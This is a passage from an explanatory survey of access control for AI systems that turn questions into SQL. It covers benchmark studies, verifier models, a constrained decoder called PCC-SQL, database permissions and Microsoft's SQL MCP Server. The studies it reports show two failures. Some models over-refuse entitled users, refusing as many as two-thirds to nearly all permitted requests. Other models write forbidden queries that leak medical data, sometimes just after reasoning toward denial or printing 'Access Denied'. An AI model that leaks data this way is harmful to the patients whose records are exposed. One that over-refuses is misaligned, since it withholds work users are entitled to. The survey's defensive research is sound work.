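A small extra test, with 298 cases from five Spider databases, covered rules about rows, such as a role that may see only one department's records. GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.2% of cases and wrongly refused users who had permission in 9.2%. DeepSeek's "Coder" variant broke the rules in half of the cases.

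### When reasoning and output disagree

A model can correctly conclude that it should deny a request and then write the query anyway. Fei and colleagues call this a "refusal cliff", a term they borrow from *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025).

Yin and colleagues studied requests for harmful content, not database access. They trained a simple classifier to estimate, from a model's internal activity at each token, how likely the model was to refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate rose as the model worked through a harmful request, stayed high, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. These models had detected the harm but complied anyway. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Reducing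 the influence of those heads made the poorly aligned models refuse far more often.

The evidence that text-to-SQL models reason their way to a refusal and then answer anyway is much weaker. Fei and colleagues report that the model's reasoning "frequently" reaches the right denial before the output contradicts it, but they give no rate, and they did not measure internal activity as Yin and colleagues did. They present one example in detail, from Snowflake's model. A user asks to mark certain overdue audits as "Overdue", but the user's role can only read those records. The model's reasoning correctly notes that the task needs an update, yet its final query only lists the audits. The printed reasoning never mentions the role's permissions or concludes that the model should refuse, so the example could equally show a model that lost track of its task.

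Klisura and colleagues found that smaller models such as Mistral 7B sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then continued with part or all of the forbidden query. A person would read this as a refusal, but a program that runs any SQL it finds in the reply would return the protected data.

### Hiding the forbidden columns

Fei and colleagues used BIRD to test whether hiding a column such as `diagnosis` from a model stops the model from querying it. They showed five models either the full schema or only the part that the role may use. In the table, "correct but unauthorised" is the number of violation-correct outcomes in each run of 1,534 questions.

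| Model | Violations, full schema | Violations, hidden columns | Correct but unauthorised, full schema | Correct but unauthorised, hidden columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Arctic R1 7B | 65.1% | 55.3% | 494 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.2% | 43.2% | 300 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, "Coder" | 49.9% | 40.1% | 329 | 54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.4% | 29.5% | 155 | 33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.7% | 26.8% | 43 | 30 |

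Hiding columns greatly reduced the most serious outcome, correct but unauthorised queries, for the four weaker models. DeepSeek's count fell from 329 to 54. GPT-5-mini produced few such queries to begin with, and its overall violation rate more than doubled when columns were hidden.

That increase is less alarming than it looks. With columns hidden, GPT-5-mini committed about 410 violations per run, but 266 of them were only failures to refuse, in which the query used only permitted columns. For example, the clerk asks what illness Keller has, and the model is shown no column for illnesses, so it queries other columns. She gets a wrong answer, perhaps a visit date, but no protected value. The full schema gave the model a better basis for refusing, because it listed a `diagnosis` column that her permissions left out. With the column hidden, the model probably treated the request as a translation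 problem rather than an access question.

A wrong answer can still do harm if the clerk believes it. A query that uses only permitted columns can also fail to protect the patient. For example, a model searching for illnesses with access only to the `clinician` column might list everyone who saw Dr Osei. The benchmark does not measure how often this happened.

The other 144 violations are a real weakness. In these, GPT-5-mini named existing columns that it had not seen, about twice as many as when it could see them. Column names are often easy to guess, and BIRD is a public benchmark, so the model may also have seen its databases in training. Hiding columns therefore needs a second control, such as a database permission or the constrained decoder of Miyamoto and colleagues, which cannot write a forbidden column name. With such a control, a guess produces only a failed query.

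### Training a model on access rules

Developers can fine-tune a model (continue its training on examples of the task) instead of relying on the prompt. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models on questions from Spider's training set, each paired with a schema and a role. They trained the models to respond with the reference query if the role had permission and with a standard refusal if it did not.

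On new Spider questions, Llama-3-SQLCoder 8B went from refusing almost none of the forbidden requests to refusing 91% of them, and its violation rate fell from 50% to 6%. But over-refusals rose from zero to 20% of all cases. Only about half of the cases called for an answer, so the model wrongly refused roughly 40% of permitted requests. The share of permitted requests that got a correct and compliant query fell from 61% to 45%.

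The results were weaker on databases unlike those in training. On BIRD the same model refused 79% of forbidden requests, and only 17% of permitted requests got a correct query, down from 38%. Qwen2.5 14B did better on BIRD, but its results on LiveSQLBench are the clearest example of over-refusal. After fine-tuning, its violation rate there was 9.4%, well below GPT-5's 17.8%, because it refused about two-thirds of permitted requests. It answered just 3.5% of permitted requests correctly. The model seems to have learned that refusing is often right, but not how to tell when it is.

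Klisura and colleagues found the same difference between familiar and unfamiliar databases. They also trained on Spider, with equal numbers of permitted and denied requests. Mistral 7B then reached an F1 of 0.933 on Spider, the best result in their study, but only 0.663 on BIRD. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.646 on BIRD after fine-tuning and 0.633 with a plain prompt, so training on Spider barely improved its BIRD score.

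*SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on conversations in which several harmless-looking questions together reveal something private, each with written reasoning about the risk. The model then learns from pairs of its own better and worse attempts. On ShieldSQL, a benchmark the team built with the same method as its training data, Llama 3 8B's accuracy at telling safe requests from unsafe ones rose from 52% to 85%. On SecureSQL, which other researchers had built, it rose only from 55% to 64%, slightly better than GPT-4o's 60%. Guessing would score about 50% on a balanced test of this kind, and 64% accuracy is too low for a control that protects medical records.

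A clinic could fine-tune a model on its own schema and roles so that the model would not have to work with an unfamiliar database. But the clinic would have to repeat the training whenever a table or role changed, whereas changing a database permission takes one command.

### A second model as verifier

Klisura and colleagues also divided the work between two models. The first writes a query without any information about permissions. The second receives the query, the user's identity and the access policy, but not the user's question. It explains what the query does, lists the tables and columns it uses, and allows or denies it.

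With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and no worked examples, the scores improved for every model that wrote the queries.

| Model writing the query | Spider, one prompt | Spider, with verifier | BIRD, one prompt | BIRD, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | 0.701 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.851 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.633 | 0.839 |
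| Mistral 7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.552 | 0.816 |

The scores with a verifier are all similar, presumably because the same model makes the decision in every row. Dividing the task also made the permitted queries more accurate. On Spider, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on these queries rose from 42% to 68%, perhaps because the model writing the SQL no longer had to check permissions too.

The verifier did not always help. When the prompts included worked examples, adding it lowered GPT-4o-mini's F1 from 0.832 to 0.775 on Spider and from 0.780 to 0.720 on BIRD. The choice of verifier mattered even more. With GPT-4o-mini still writing the Spider queries, switching the verifier to Llama 3.1 8B reduced F1 from 0.877 to 0.675. Precision was 0.527 with Llama, so nearly half of the refusals were mistaken.

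These results are unsurprising because the control is itself a model. It finds the query's columns and compares them with the policy by generating text, and it can get either step wrong. Long policies make this harder. Klisura and colleagues divided the BIRD policies into short (about 2,700 characters), medium (about 8,000), and long (about 22,700), with the long ones resembling a large company's permissions. The verifier's F1 fell from 0.904 on short policies to 0.690 on long ones, and they report that its leakage rate, the share of forbidden queries it let through, rose from 5.5% to 33%.

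The 33% leakage rate is uncertain because it may conflict with the recall of 0.974 that the same table gives for long policies. If that is recall on refusals, the verifier missed only 2.6% of forbidden queries, and a leakage rate of 33% is impossible. The numbers are consistent if precision and recall refer to permitted requests instead. The verifier made many more mistakes with long policies under either reading, but whether they were mostly leaks or mostly over-refusals depends on which reading is right.

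Ordinary software has no such difficulty with long policies. Both research teams labeled their test cases with a program that compares a query's columns with a role's permissions. For explicit column rules, that program could replace the verifier and would apply the policy exactly. A model might still be useful for explaining denials to the user or judging requests that column rules don't cover.

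### Refusing people who have permission

The opposite failure, over-refusal, comes from the model's general safety training. Sullutrone and colleagues tested whether a schema full of names, email addresses and medical details would be enough to make a model refuse. Every user in their tests was entitled to the data, so every refusal was an over-refusal.

They started with popular health datasets from Kaggle, a data-sharing site. Most of these were anonymous, so a language model added columns such as email address, phone number and date of birth, along with invented records. The model then wrote 15 questions for each of the 319 resulting databases. A third involved no personal data ("How many patients have been hospitalized today?"), a third asked for personal details, and a third combined personal details with sensitive ones, such as the email addresses of all patients with heart disease.

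Seven models answered each question five times, under different system prompts. One prompt only told the model to be helpful, respectful and honest. Another was the longer original prompt for Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The longer prompt also warns against harmful, unethical or illegal content but does not mention databases or privacy. On average, Llama 2 refused 6% of questions with the short prompt and 78% with the long one. In the worst condition it refused 97%. Under the long prompt it refused 58% of the questions that involved no personal data, apparently because the schema contained sensitive columns.

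Newer models refused much less often. When the prompt contained the schema without sample records, Llama 3 refused up to 18% of questions about personal and sensitive data and Llama 3.1 up to 9%. Phi-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini stayed below 1% in every condition. Sullutrone and colleagues counted a question as refused if any of the five replies was a refusal, so these rates are higher than a user would see. If replies were independent and equally likely to be refusals, 18% by that count would mean a refusal in about 4% of single replies.

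Telling the models that the user had permission led to more refusals. Sullutrone and colleagues added a sentence stating that the model had the necessary permissions, including for personal data, and should not refuse on grounds of sensitivity. The Llama models' refusal rates more than doubled in almost every condition. Llama 3's rate reached 40%, and Llama 2's rose from single figures to nearly 100% in some cases. The criminal-law tests produced a similar result when the prompt stated the user's legal authority. Sullutrone and colleagues suspect that the models treated the sentence as an attempt to get round their safety training. That is plausible, because people who want to misuse a model do write such sentences, and the model cannot check whether they are true.

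GPT-4o-mini appears in all three studies. It refused almost no one when it saw only a sensitive schema, but when Fei and colleagues gave it a list of permissions to apply, it wrongly refused about a fifth of the entitled users on Spider. Those over-refusals probably came from misapplying the list, not from general caution about personal data, so gentler safety training would not have fixed them. A clinic could avoid both kinds of over-refusal by having its software check the permissions and using the model only to translate questions into SQL.

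### Tests with newer models

In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) later tested newer models on related tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini acted as office agents and called ready-made tools instead of writing SQL. They worked with imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track tasks and support requests. The authors work at Redpanda, a data company, and the study evaluates Redpanda's own access control.

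Without any rules about data, the agents failed in 63.3% of trials. An agent failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through. Six explicit rules in the prompt reduced the failure rate only to 57.6%, while adding a control outside the model reduced it to 0.2%. The tasks focused on situations where the rules mattered, so these are not failure rates for everyday work.

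The 57.6% also overstates how badly the agents behaved. Most of it comes from protected data reaching the model, which can happen as soon as a tool returns a record containing a sensitive field, even if the model is careful afterwards. The rules had far more effect on what the user saw, cutting the share of answers with exact protected values from 27.5% to 3.7%. So the agents were fairly good at withholding information they should never have received. That may be enough when the user is honest, but a prompt injection or a persistent questioner could still extract data that is already in the model's context.

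Millstone and colleagues also had a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, review the answers that Sonnet 4.6 wrote. Failures remained at 58.6% because the reviewer saw only the final text, after the data had reached the first model and any forbidden change had gone through. The verifier that Klisura and colleagues tested is much better placed because it acts before the query runs.

*When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) describes a test of two more recent models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The rules in this test protected the consistency of the data, not who could read it. One rule limited each instructor to five advisees. The models wrote SQL for each scenario five times without seeing the rules and five times with all six in the prompt. Stating the rules led to more checks, but the SQL also became more complicated and varied, and each new statement enforced the rules in its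 own way. Some of the SQL contained unfilled placeholders that would have corrupted the database without warning. The paper proposes storing such rules in the database, which then applies them to every statement, whichever model or person wrote it.

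## PCC-SQL, a decoder that cannot write a forbidden column

Miyamoto and colleagues built the PCC-SQL (Policy-Conditioned Constrained SQL Generation) decoder to keep forbidden columns out of a query. It also distinguishes between different uses of the same column. For example, a clinic may want a manager to see its nurses' average salary but not any individual nurse's salary. A rule that only allows or denies the whole `salary` column cannot express that policy.

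### Removing a token from the choice

Before writing each token, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = e^s(v) / Σ e^s(w),

where s(v) is the score of token v and the sum runs over all tokens w. The model then draws a token at random from this distribution or, as in all the PCC-SQL tests, takes the most probable one.

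Suppose a model has written `SELECT` and only four continuations are plausible, one of which is the forbidden column `salary`. Setting the score of `salary` to minus infinity reduces its probability to zero and raises the other three probabilities by the same factor.

| Next token | Score | Probability | Probability without `salary` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `salary` | 4 | 64% | 0% |
| `AVG` | 3 | 24% | 67% |
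| `name` | 2 | 9% | 24% |
| `job` | 1 | 3% | 9% |

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) contrasts this masking with prompting and fine-tuning, which only change a token's probability. A persuasive request might raise the model's score for `salary` from 4 to 14, but the mask then sets that score to minus infinity.

The general technique is constrained decoding, which developers mostly use to keep a model's output in a required format. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that already runs in widely used open-source software for serving models. An early example for SQL was PICARD, a parser from 2021. *Semantic Parsing for Complex Data Retrieval* (2023) reports that PICARD almost eliminated invalid queries and stopped models from selecting columns that a table doesn't have. PCC-SQL handles columns the user isn't allowed to see in much the same way that PICARD handles columns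 that don't exist.

*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that a token can cover part of a name or run across several words, so masking a column name takes more than banning one token. If a model writes `salary` as `sal` followed by `ary`, a ban on `sal` would also block `sales_region`. PCC-SQL therefore stores column names as a tree of token sequences and permits only tokens that can still lead to an allowed name.

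### Four policies and four positions

Each column gets one of four policies, and each place where a column name can appear in a query counts as one of four positions.

| Policy | Output | Join | Filter | Inside COUNT, SUM or AVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Condition only | no | yes | yes | no |
| Aggregate only | no | no | no | yes |
| Hidden | no | no | no | no |

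"Output" includes the columns a query groups or sorts by, since these also reveal something about individual values.

A component called the state tracker rereads the unfinished query before each new token. It notes the current clause, the tables in use and whether an aggregate function is open. In the supported part of SQL, this is enough to determine the position of the next column name. If P(c) is the policy of column c and ρ is the current position, the model may write any column in

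Allowed = {c in the tables in use, where the table above permits P(c) at ρ}.

The mask removes all other column names. If no column remains, PCC-SQL ends the query, discards what the model has written and returns a refusal. It does the same if the query uses SQL that the tracker doesn't support.

### A question about nurses' pay

Suppose the clinic's `staff` table has public `name` and `job` columns, an aggregate-only `salary` column and a hidden `home_address` column. A manager asks, "What do the nurses earn?"

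1. The model writes `SELECT`. The next column name would be an output, so the mask removes `salary` and `home_address`. With the scores in the earlier table, the model would have written `salary`, but now its most probable token is `AVG`. The mask leaves `AVG` alone because it is the name of a function.
2. The model writes `AVG(`. The next column name is now inside an aggregate, where the policy permits `salary`, and the model writes it.
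3. The model closes the bracket and writes `FROM staff WHERE`. The next column name is a filter. The mask removes `salary` again, so the model cannot narrow the query to nurses who earn above some amount, but it can write `job`.

The result is `SELECT AVG(salary) FROM staff WHERE job = 'nurse';`. The model could not have written `MAX(salary)` either, which is sensible because the highest salary is one person's exact salary. If there is only one nurse, the average is also one person's exact salary, but PCC-SQL allows that query.

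An ordinary block on `salary` would have rejected this query as well as `SELECT salary`. Miyamoto and colleagues measured how often that happens on Spider-CU and BIRD-CU, versions of the Spider and BIRD benchmarks with the four policies added. The reference query complied for 66.2% of Spider-CU questions and 53.7% of BIRD-CU questions. When they allowed only public and hidden columns, the shares fell to 36.8% and 11.9%. Much of the difference probably comes from identifiers such as staff numbers, which many questions need for joining two tables but not for display.

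### Leaks on three benchmarks

The third benchmark is the version of Spider that Klisura and colleagues built, which has only public and hidden columns. Miyamoto and colleagues ran PCC-SQL with three open models and compared it with four other methods. In "check and retry", software checks each query and sends any violation back to the model to be rewritten, up to three times. The verifier is a second call to the same model. IterGen is an existing decoder that backtracks when a check finds a violation. The table gives leakage on the Klisura benchmark as a percentage of all questions. The figures in brackets are coverage, the share of questions that got a compliant query.

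| Method | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 22.43 (35.6) | 40.90 (36.1) | 1.69 (22.7) |
| Model verifier | 13.53 (28.4) | 28.76 (31.1) | 0.48 (20.4) |
| Check and retry | 0.19 (37.6) | 0.32 (36.8) | 0.23 (22.7) |
| IterGen | 7.34 (44.1) | 3.51 (46.2) | 7.11 (53.6) |
| PCC-SQL | 0 (86.6) | 0 (59.8) | 0 (79.1) |

PCC-SQL also had no leaks on Spider-CU or BIRD-CU. Its highest coverage was 88.7%, with the smaller Qwen model on Spider-CU. It used at most about 10% more tokens than a plain prompt, while the verifier nearly doubled the token count in some tests.

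The zeros are expected, since the mask and the scoring apply the same permission table. They are still some evidence that the software works, because a tracker that often mistook a filter for an output would probably have let a violation through somewhere in the three benchmarks' 22,192 questions. But these were ordinary questions, not written to produce odd SQL that might confuse the tracker.

The small leaks from check and retry are an artefact of the test. The checking software had already found these violations, but the model ran out of attempts and the test counted its last query as a leak. A working system would refuse to run that query.

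### Permitted queries that answer something else

The 88.7% coverage figure counts 917 compliant queries, whether or not they returned what the user asked for. Of these, 609 responded to questions that the policy allowed, and only 323 of those returned the right result. The other 308 of the 917 responded to questions whose reference query broke the policy, so there was no correct answer to compare them with.

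Miyamoto and colleagues call those 308 queries recoveries. Some must be real, because about 40% of the forbidden column uses in BIRD-CU's reference queries were inside an aggregate, as in `COUNT(staff_id)`, and `COUNT(*)` often gives the same number without naming the column. But the paper's main example, rewriting a salary as an average, can explain very few of them, since only 23 of the 451 forbidden uses on Spider-CU involved an aggregate-only column, and none did on BIRD-CU.

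"Recovery" is harder to defend on the Klisura benchmark, where a hidden column has no permitted use and a compliant query must leave it out. The smaller Qwen model still produced a compliant query for 81% of the questions that called for a refusal, but nobody ran these queries to see what they returned. If the clerk asks for Maria Keller's diagnosis and gets her postcode, the response counts as a success on this measure, though Fei and colleagues would count it as a violation.

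The mask makes such substitutions likely because it works one token at a time. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) points out that masked output generally differs from what the model would write if it considered the whole constraint from the start. In the salary example, `AVG` was the model's second choice. With slightly different scores, the model would have written `name`, and the manager would have received a list of nurses. That query is safe and she would notice the mistake, but a substituted number would be harder to spot. PCC-SQL could reduce this risk by recording when the mask removes the model's first choice, so that the application can warn the user.

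For questions that the policy allowed, Miyamoto and colleagues compared each query's result with the reference result. With the largest model, PCC-SQL was right on 48.2% of these questions on Spider-CU and 18.2% on BIRD-CU, while the same model with a plain prompt was right on 33.8% and 4.9%. With the two smaller models, PCC-SQL scored 5 to 18 points below the prompting methods.

The large model's gain evidently comes from the decoder preventing it from refusing, presumably because a refusal is not valid SQL. Without the decoder, the model was given the rules in its prompt and refused 93% of BIRD-CU questions, although the policy allowed more than half of them. PCC-SQL used the same prompt, which also invited the model to answer "REFUSE", and got a compliant query for 77% of the questions. The decoder removes many over-refusals, but it also removes the model's judgement in cases where that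 might help, such as a request for everyone who saw the HIV doctor.

Masking forbidden columns cannot fully explain the smaller models' losses. The tests always took the most probable token, so masking those columns should have left an already compliant query unchanged. Yet with the smaller Qwen model, PCC-SQL got 323 of the 684 permitted Spider-CU questions right, while check and retry got 404, nearly all with compliant queries. Some of the missing answers needed SQL that PCC-SQL does not support, and other details of the decoder may explain others. Masking can also improve accuracy, as it did for every model tested on Spider in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), where the mask enforced only SQL grammar.

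### How far the guarantee goes

PCC-SQL guarantees only that no single query within its supported part of SQL breaks the policy. It does not support named subqueries, window functions, `CASE` expressions, or operations that combine whole queries, such as `UNION`. About 92% of the reference queries use none of these. PCC-SQL refuses the rest, so these gaps cause over-refusals rather than leaks.

The guarantee also depends on choosing the right policy. If the clinic marked `diagnosis` as "condition only", the clerk could still get the query from the first section that lists the names of everyone with HIV. The policy permits this query because the diagnosis appears only in the filter, so the leakage rate stays at zero. In *Projection policies*, the database company Snowflake gives a similar warning about its own control, which keeps a column out of results but not out of filters. If a column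 must not leak at all, it advises leaving the column out of the data or using differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to results.

A program, rather than a data owner, wrote the policies for Spider-CU and BIRD-CU. It hid columns whose names contained words such as "email", "age" or "nationality", and assigned most of the others according to how the benchmarks' own reference queries used them. For instance, a column that those queries used only inside aggregates became aggregate only, so questions about its average were almost guaranteed to comply. The program's list of sensitive words does not include diagnosis, race or religion, and the program would usually have made the clinic's `diagnosis` column public. The paper reports that, on inspection, 36 of 40 sampled assignments were plausible and 4 were borderline, but real policies might allow far fewer useful queries.

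PCC-SQL also needs the model's token scores, so Miyamoto and colleagues tested it only on open models. Closed models now offer partial substitutes. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes how developers can supply a grammar that restricts what GPT-6 Astra can write as input to a tool. The SQL example in OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* accepts any identifier as a column, but a developer could replace that rule with two lists of allowed columns, one for outputs and a longer one for use inside `AVG`. That would reproduce the salary example without direct access to the scores. OpenAI warns that its interface may reject complex grammars, so it could reject one for a hospital schema with hundreds of tables. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* also restricts Claude to a developer's data format, and ordinary software could convert output in a suitably restricted format into SQL.

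*GRID* (Arjmandi, 2026) presents a similar decoder for company databases that aims to enforce each role's policy and record every decision.

### If the database also enforces the policy

PCC-SQL has no rules about how a query uses a column, but a database can enforce such rules without the model's help. AWS's *Aggregation analysis rule* enforces them in Clean Rooms, a service that lets companies query each other's data. A table's owner decides which columns a query may aggregate, which it may join on, and which it may filter or group by. The owner must also set a minimum number of distinct values for each result row, such as 100 customers, and the service drops any row that covers fewer.

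With such a rule in place, the decoder would prevent few if any further leaks. It would mainly guard against a misconfigured database, just as the database would catch forbidden queries that a faulty tracker let through. The case for adding the decoder then depends on whether it gives users more correct answers than a model that retries when the database rejects its query. Check and retry reasonably approximates this setup. The table shows how many permitted questions each method answered correctly.

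| Model | Spider-CU, check and retry | Spider-CU, PCC-SQL | BIRD-CU, check and retry | BIRD-CU, PCC-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 59.1% | 47.2% | 17.7% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 52.9% | 35.5% | 18.0% | 11.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 32.9% | 48.2% | 4.3% | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.9% | not tested | 46.1% | not tested |

PCC-SQL helped only the model that refused too much. Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, did far better with check and retry than any open model with either method. A clinic that can use a strong hosted model would therefore do better to let the database reject forbidden queries and return the error to the model. The decoder makes more sense for a clinic that must run a small model on its own machines and cannot enforce such detailed rules in its database.

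## Database permissions and fixed query tools

A clinic can have its database reject forbidden queries by using permissions, a feature that long predates language models. An administrator sets the permissions, and the database applies them to every query, whether a person, a program or a model wrote it.

### The clerk's query against four controls

The clerk's question about Maria Keller led to this query:

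`SELECT diagnosis FROM visits WHERE name = 'Maria Keller';`

A column grant lists the columns that an account may read. For the billing account, the clinic would run:

`GRANT SELECT (name, postcode, age, clinician, visit_date) ON visits TO billing;`

The clerk's query then fails with a permission error. A query that uses `diagnosis` only as a filter fails too, because the account needs permission for every column in the query.

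A view is a stored query that users can treat like a table. *Views, Authorization, and Locking in a Relational Data Base System* (Chamberlin, Gray and Traiger, 1974) proposed attaching permissions to the columns of views. The clinic could create a view named `billing_visits` without the diagnosis column and give the clerk access to the view but not to the table. The model's query on `visits` would then fail, and a query for the diagnosis column in `billing_visits` would return an error that the column doesn't exist.

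Masking keeps the column but changes the returned value. The query succeeds and returns one row, containing something like `****`. Fei and colleagues warn that such silent suppression is hard to debug. Masking can also be incomplete. If a product masks only the displayed value, queries can still filter on the real one.

Row-level security adds a condition to each query. In Oracle's version, which Byun (2004), in *Access Control by Query Modification*, sets out step by step, the database calls a function that the administrator has written. The function returns a condition, and the database appends it to the user's query before running it. Suppose the clinic lets clinicians see only their own patients. If Dr Brandt asks for Keller's diagnosis, the database runs:

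`SELECT diagnosis FROM visits WHERE name = 'Maria Keller' AND clinician = 'Dr Brandt';`

No row matches, so the result is empty. But row-level security doesn't suit the clerk, because she needs every patient's row for her invoices, and a rule about rows cannot remove one column from them.

| Control on the clerk's account | What her query returns |
|---|---|
| Column grant without `diagnosis` | a permission error |
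| View without `diagnosis` | an error: no access to the table, or no such column in the view |
| Masking of `diagnosis` | one row containing `****` |
| Row-level security that admits all patients | "HIV" |
| Row-level security that hides Dr Osei's patients | no rows, and no invoice for Keller either |

A permission error is more useful to an assistant than an empty result because it lets the assistant tell the clerk that her role doesn't cover diagnoses. If the database returns no rows instead, the assistant may well tell her, falsely, that Keller has no diagnosis on record.

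### Rewriting a query or rejecting it

Row-level security descends from a design that Stonebraker and Wong (1974), in *Access Control in a Relational Data Base Management System by Query Modification*, described for INGRES, an early database system at Berkeley. INGRES changed each query into one that could not break the rules, in three steps:

1. It listed the columns that the query used in its output or its conditions.
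2. It found the user's permissions that covered all of those columns. Each permission could carry a condition, such as "the department is toys".
3. It added those conditions to the query.

If the user's own condition is Q and the permissions carry conditions Q₁ to Qₖ, the database runs the query with the condition

Q AND (Q₁ OR … OR Qₖ).

In the paper's simplest example, an employee named Smith, who may see only his own record, asks for Jones's salary. The new condition requires the name to be both Jones and Smith, so the query returns nothing.

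Averages cause more trouble. The paper's sample company has six employees:

| Name | Department | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | toy | 10,000 |
| Jones | toy | 15,000 |
| Adams | candy | 12,000 |
| Evans | candy | 14,000 |
| Baker | admin | 20,000 |
| Harding | admin | 40,000 |

Adams is allowed to see salaries only in the toy department, and he asks for the average salary in the company. The true answer is 111,000 / 6 = 18,500. INGRES could add the toy department condition inside the average, which would give 25,000 / 2 = 12,500. Adams would see a plausible number with no sign that it leaves out four of the six employees. Stonebraker and Wong acknowledged that this was "probably not what he wants".

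Administrators could therefore exempt averages over a whole table, which would give Adams the true 18,500. But if Adams asked for the average salary of everyone whose name came after "AAAAA" in the alphabet, which means the same thing, he would again get 12,500, because adding a condition removed the exemption.

Another of the paper's examples shows the same flaw without using averages. Jones may see the names and salaries of employees who earn more than their managers. He asks for the names of those employees, in a query that reads the table once for the employees and once for the managers. INGRES applies the restriction both times, so he gets only employees whose managers also earn more than their own managers. A simpler query for names and salaries gives him the full list. The results of a structural control can therefore also depend on phrasing, in this case the phrasing of the SQL. Users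 of a text-to-SQL system usually don't see the SQL, so they can't tell that another version would have returned more.

*Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control* (Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues, 2004) proposed rejecting such queries instead. The administrator defines views of the data each user may see. Users still write queries against the full tables, and the database accepts a query only if those views contain enough information to answer it. The paper calls this design the "non-Truman model" and silent rewriting the "Truman model", after the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero doesn't know that his world is artificial.

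Kanza, Mendelzon and colleagues state the difference between the Truman and non-Truman models in *Authorization-Transparent Access Control for XML Under the Non-Truman Model*. Let D be the whole database, D_u the part the user may see, and Q the query. The Truman model returns Q(D_u), although the user asked for Q(D). The non-Truman model returns Q(D) or rejects the query.

To decide, the database looks for a query Q′ that uses only the permitted views V and always gives the same result as Q:

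Q′(V(D)) = Q(D) for every possible D.

Adams's query for the company average fails this test, because two companies with identical toy departments can have different company-wide averages. His query for the toy department's average passes and again returns 12,500, which this time is the average he asked for.

Rizvi and colleagues also introduced a weaker test, which requires the two queries to agree only on databases whose permitted views have the same contents as they do now. Byun gives the example of a student who may see average grades for courses with more than ten students. Whether a query about course 101 passes depends on how many students are enrolled in it. The decision reveals no additional information, because it depends only on views the student is already allowed to read.

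Rejection prevents misleading answers, but it also blocks many reasonable queries. Suppose Dr Brandt asks for the diagnosis of Ruth Simon, one of Brandt's own patients. The query `SELECT diagnosis FROM visits WHERE name = 'Ruth Simon'` fails the test because Brandt's view doesn't show whether Simon has also seen Dr Osei. The model has to add `AND clinician = 'Dr Brandt'`, so it needs access to the policy. Kanza and colleagues also note that the test may be undecidable in general, which means no program could settle every case. A practical checker therefore has to reject some queries it should accept.

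Silent filtering also has the advantage of hiding whether a single record exists. If Brandt searches for Maria Keller and gets an empty result, Brandt can't tell whether Keller is a patient at the clinic. A message that appeared only for existing but forbidden records would reveal that she sees the clinic's only other doctor, who runs the HIV service. Filtering therefore suits lookups, but for totals and averages the system needs to either reject the query or label the result with the records it covers.

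### Microsoft's SQL MCP Server

A clinic can also prevent the model from writing any SQL. Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes a free, open-source program that sits between an AI agent and a database. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for how agents find and call outside tools. The server is part of Data API builder, Microsoft's software for giving applications controlled access to databases. In *Data API builder 2.1.5*, Robles (2026) announced a version in October that further hardens the agent interface.

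Microsoft's main reason for excluding model-written SQL is accuracy. A model can write different queries for the same question, and its subtlest errors tend to occur in the complex queries users most want help with. Microsoft's *Considering NL2SQL?* (2026) argues that a dropped table would be better than a wrong answer, because somebody would notice the missing table. Microsoft considers human review of each query unrealistic, since most users can't judge SQL and would approve mistakes. It also compares model-written SQL to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a form changes the meaning of a query. When a model writes the query, the prompt, the conversation and any retrieved text can all affect what the database runs. Microsoft still recommends model-written SQL for software development and open-ended exploration.

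The server offers seven fixed tools, which Microsoft's *Data manipulation language (DML) tools in SQL MCP Server* describes.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `describe_entities` | lists the tables, views and procedures that the role may use |
| `read_records` | reads rows from one table or view |
| `aggregate_records` | counts, sums, averages, or finds a minimum or maximum in one table or view |
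| `create_record`, `update_record`, `delete_record` | add, change or remove a row |
| `execute_entity` | runs a stored procedure, which a developer has written in advance |

To read data, the model fills in a kind of form. For Keller's visit dates, it would supply:

`entity: "visits", select: "visit_date", filter: "name eq 'Maria Keller'"`

Ordinary software turns this into SQL:

`SELECT visit_date FROM visits WHERE name = @param0;`

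The server passes the name to the database separately, as a parameter, so text inside it cannot alter the query. The same form always produces the same SQL, but the model can fill in the form differently when asked the same question again. If the model picks the wrong table or filter, the server will still produce a valid query that answers the wrong question.

The server enforces permissions by role. According to Microsoft's *Authorization and roles in Data API builder*, each request runs under exactly one role. The application can name that role in the request, but the server rejects the request unless the user's sign-in token, a signed proof of identity, lists the same role. Typing "I'm Dr Osei" into the chat therefore doesn't change the user's role. For each role, the clinic sets which operations and fields are available in each table. The server rejects any web request that refers to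 an excluded field, and Microsoft applies the same role rules to the agent's tools, so the model should get an error if it requests `diagnosis` under the billing role.

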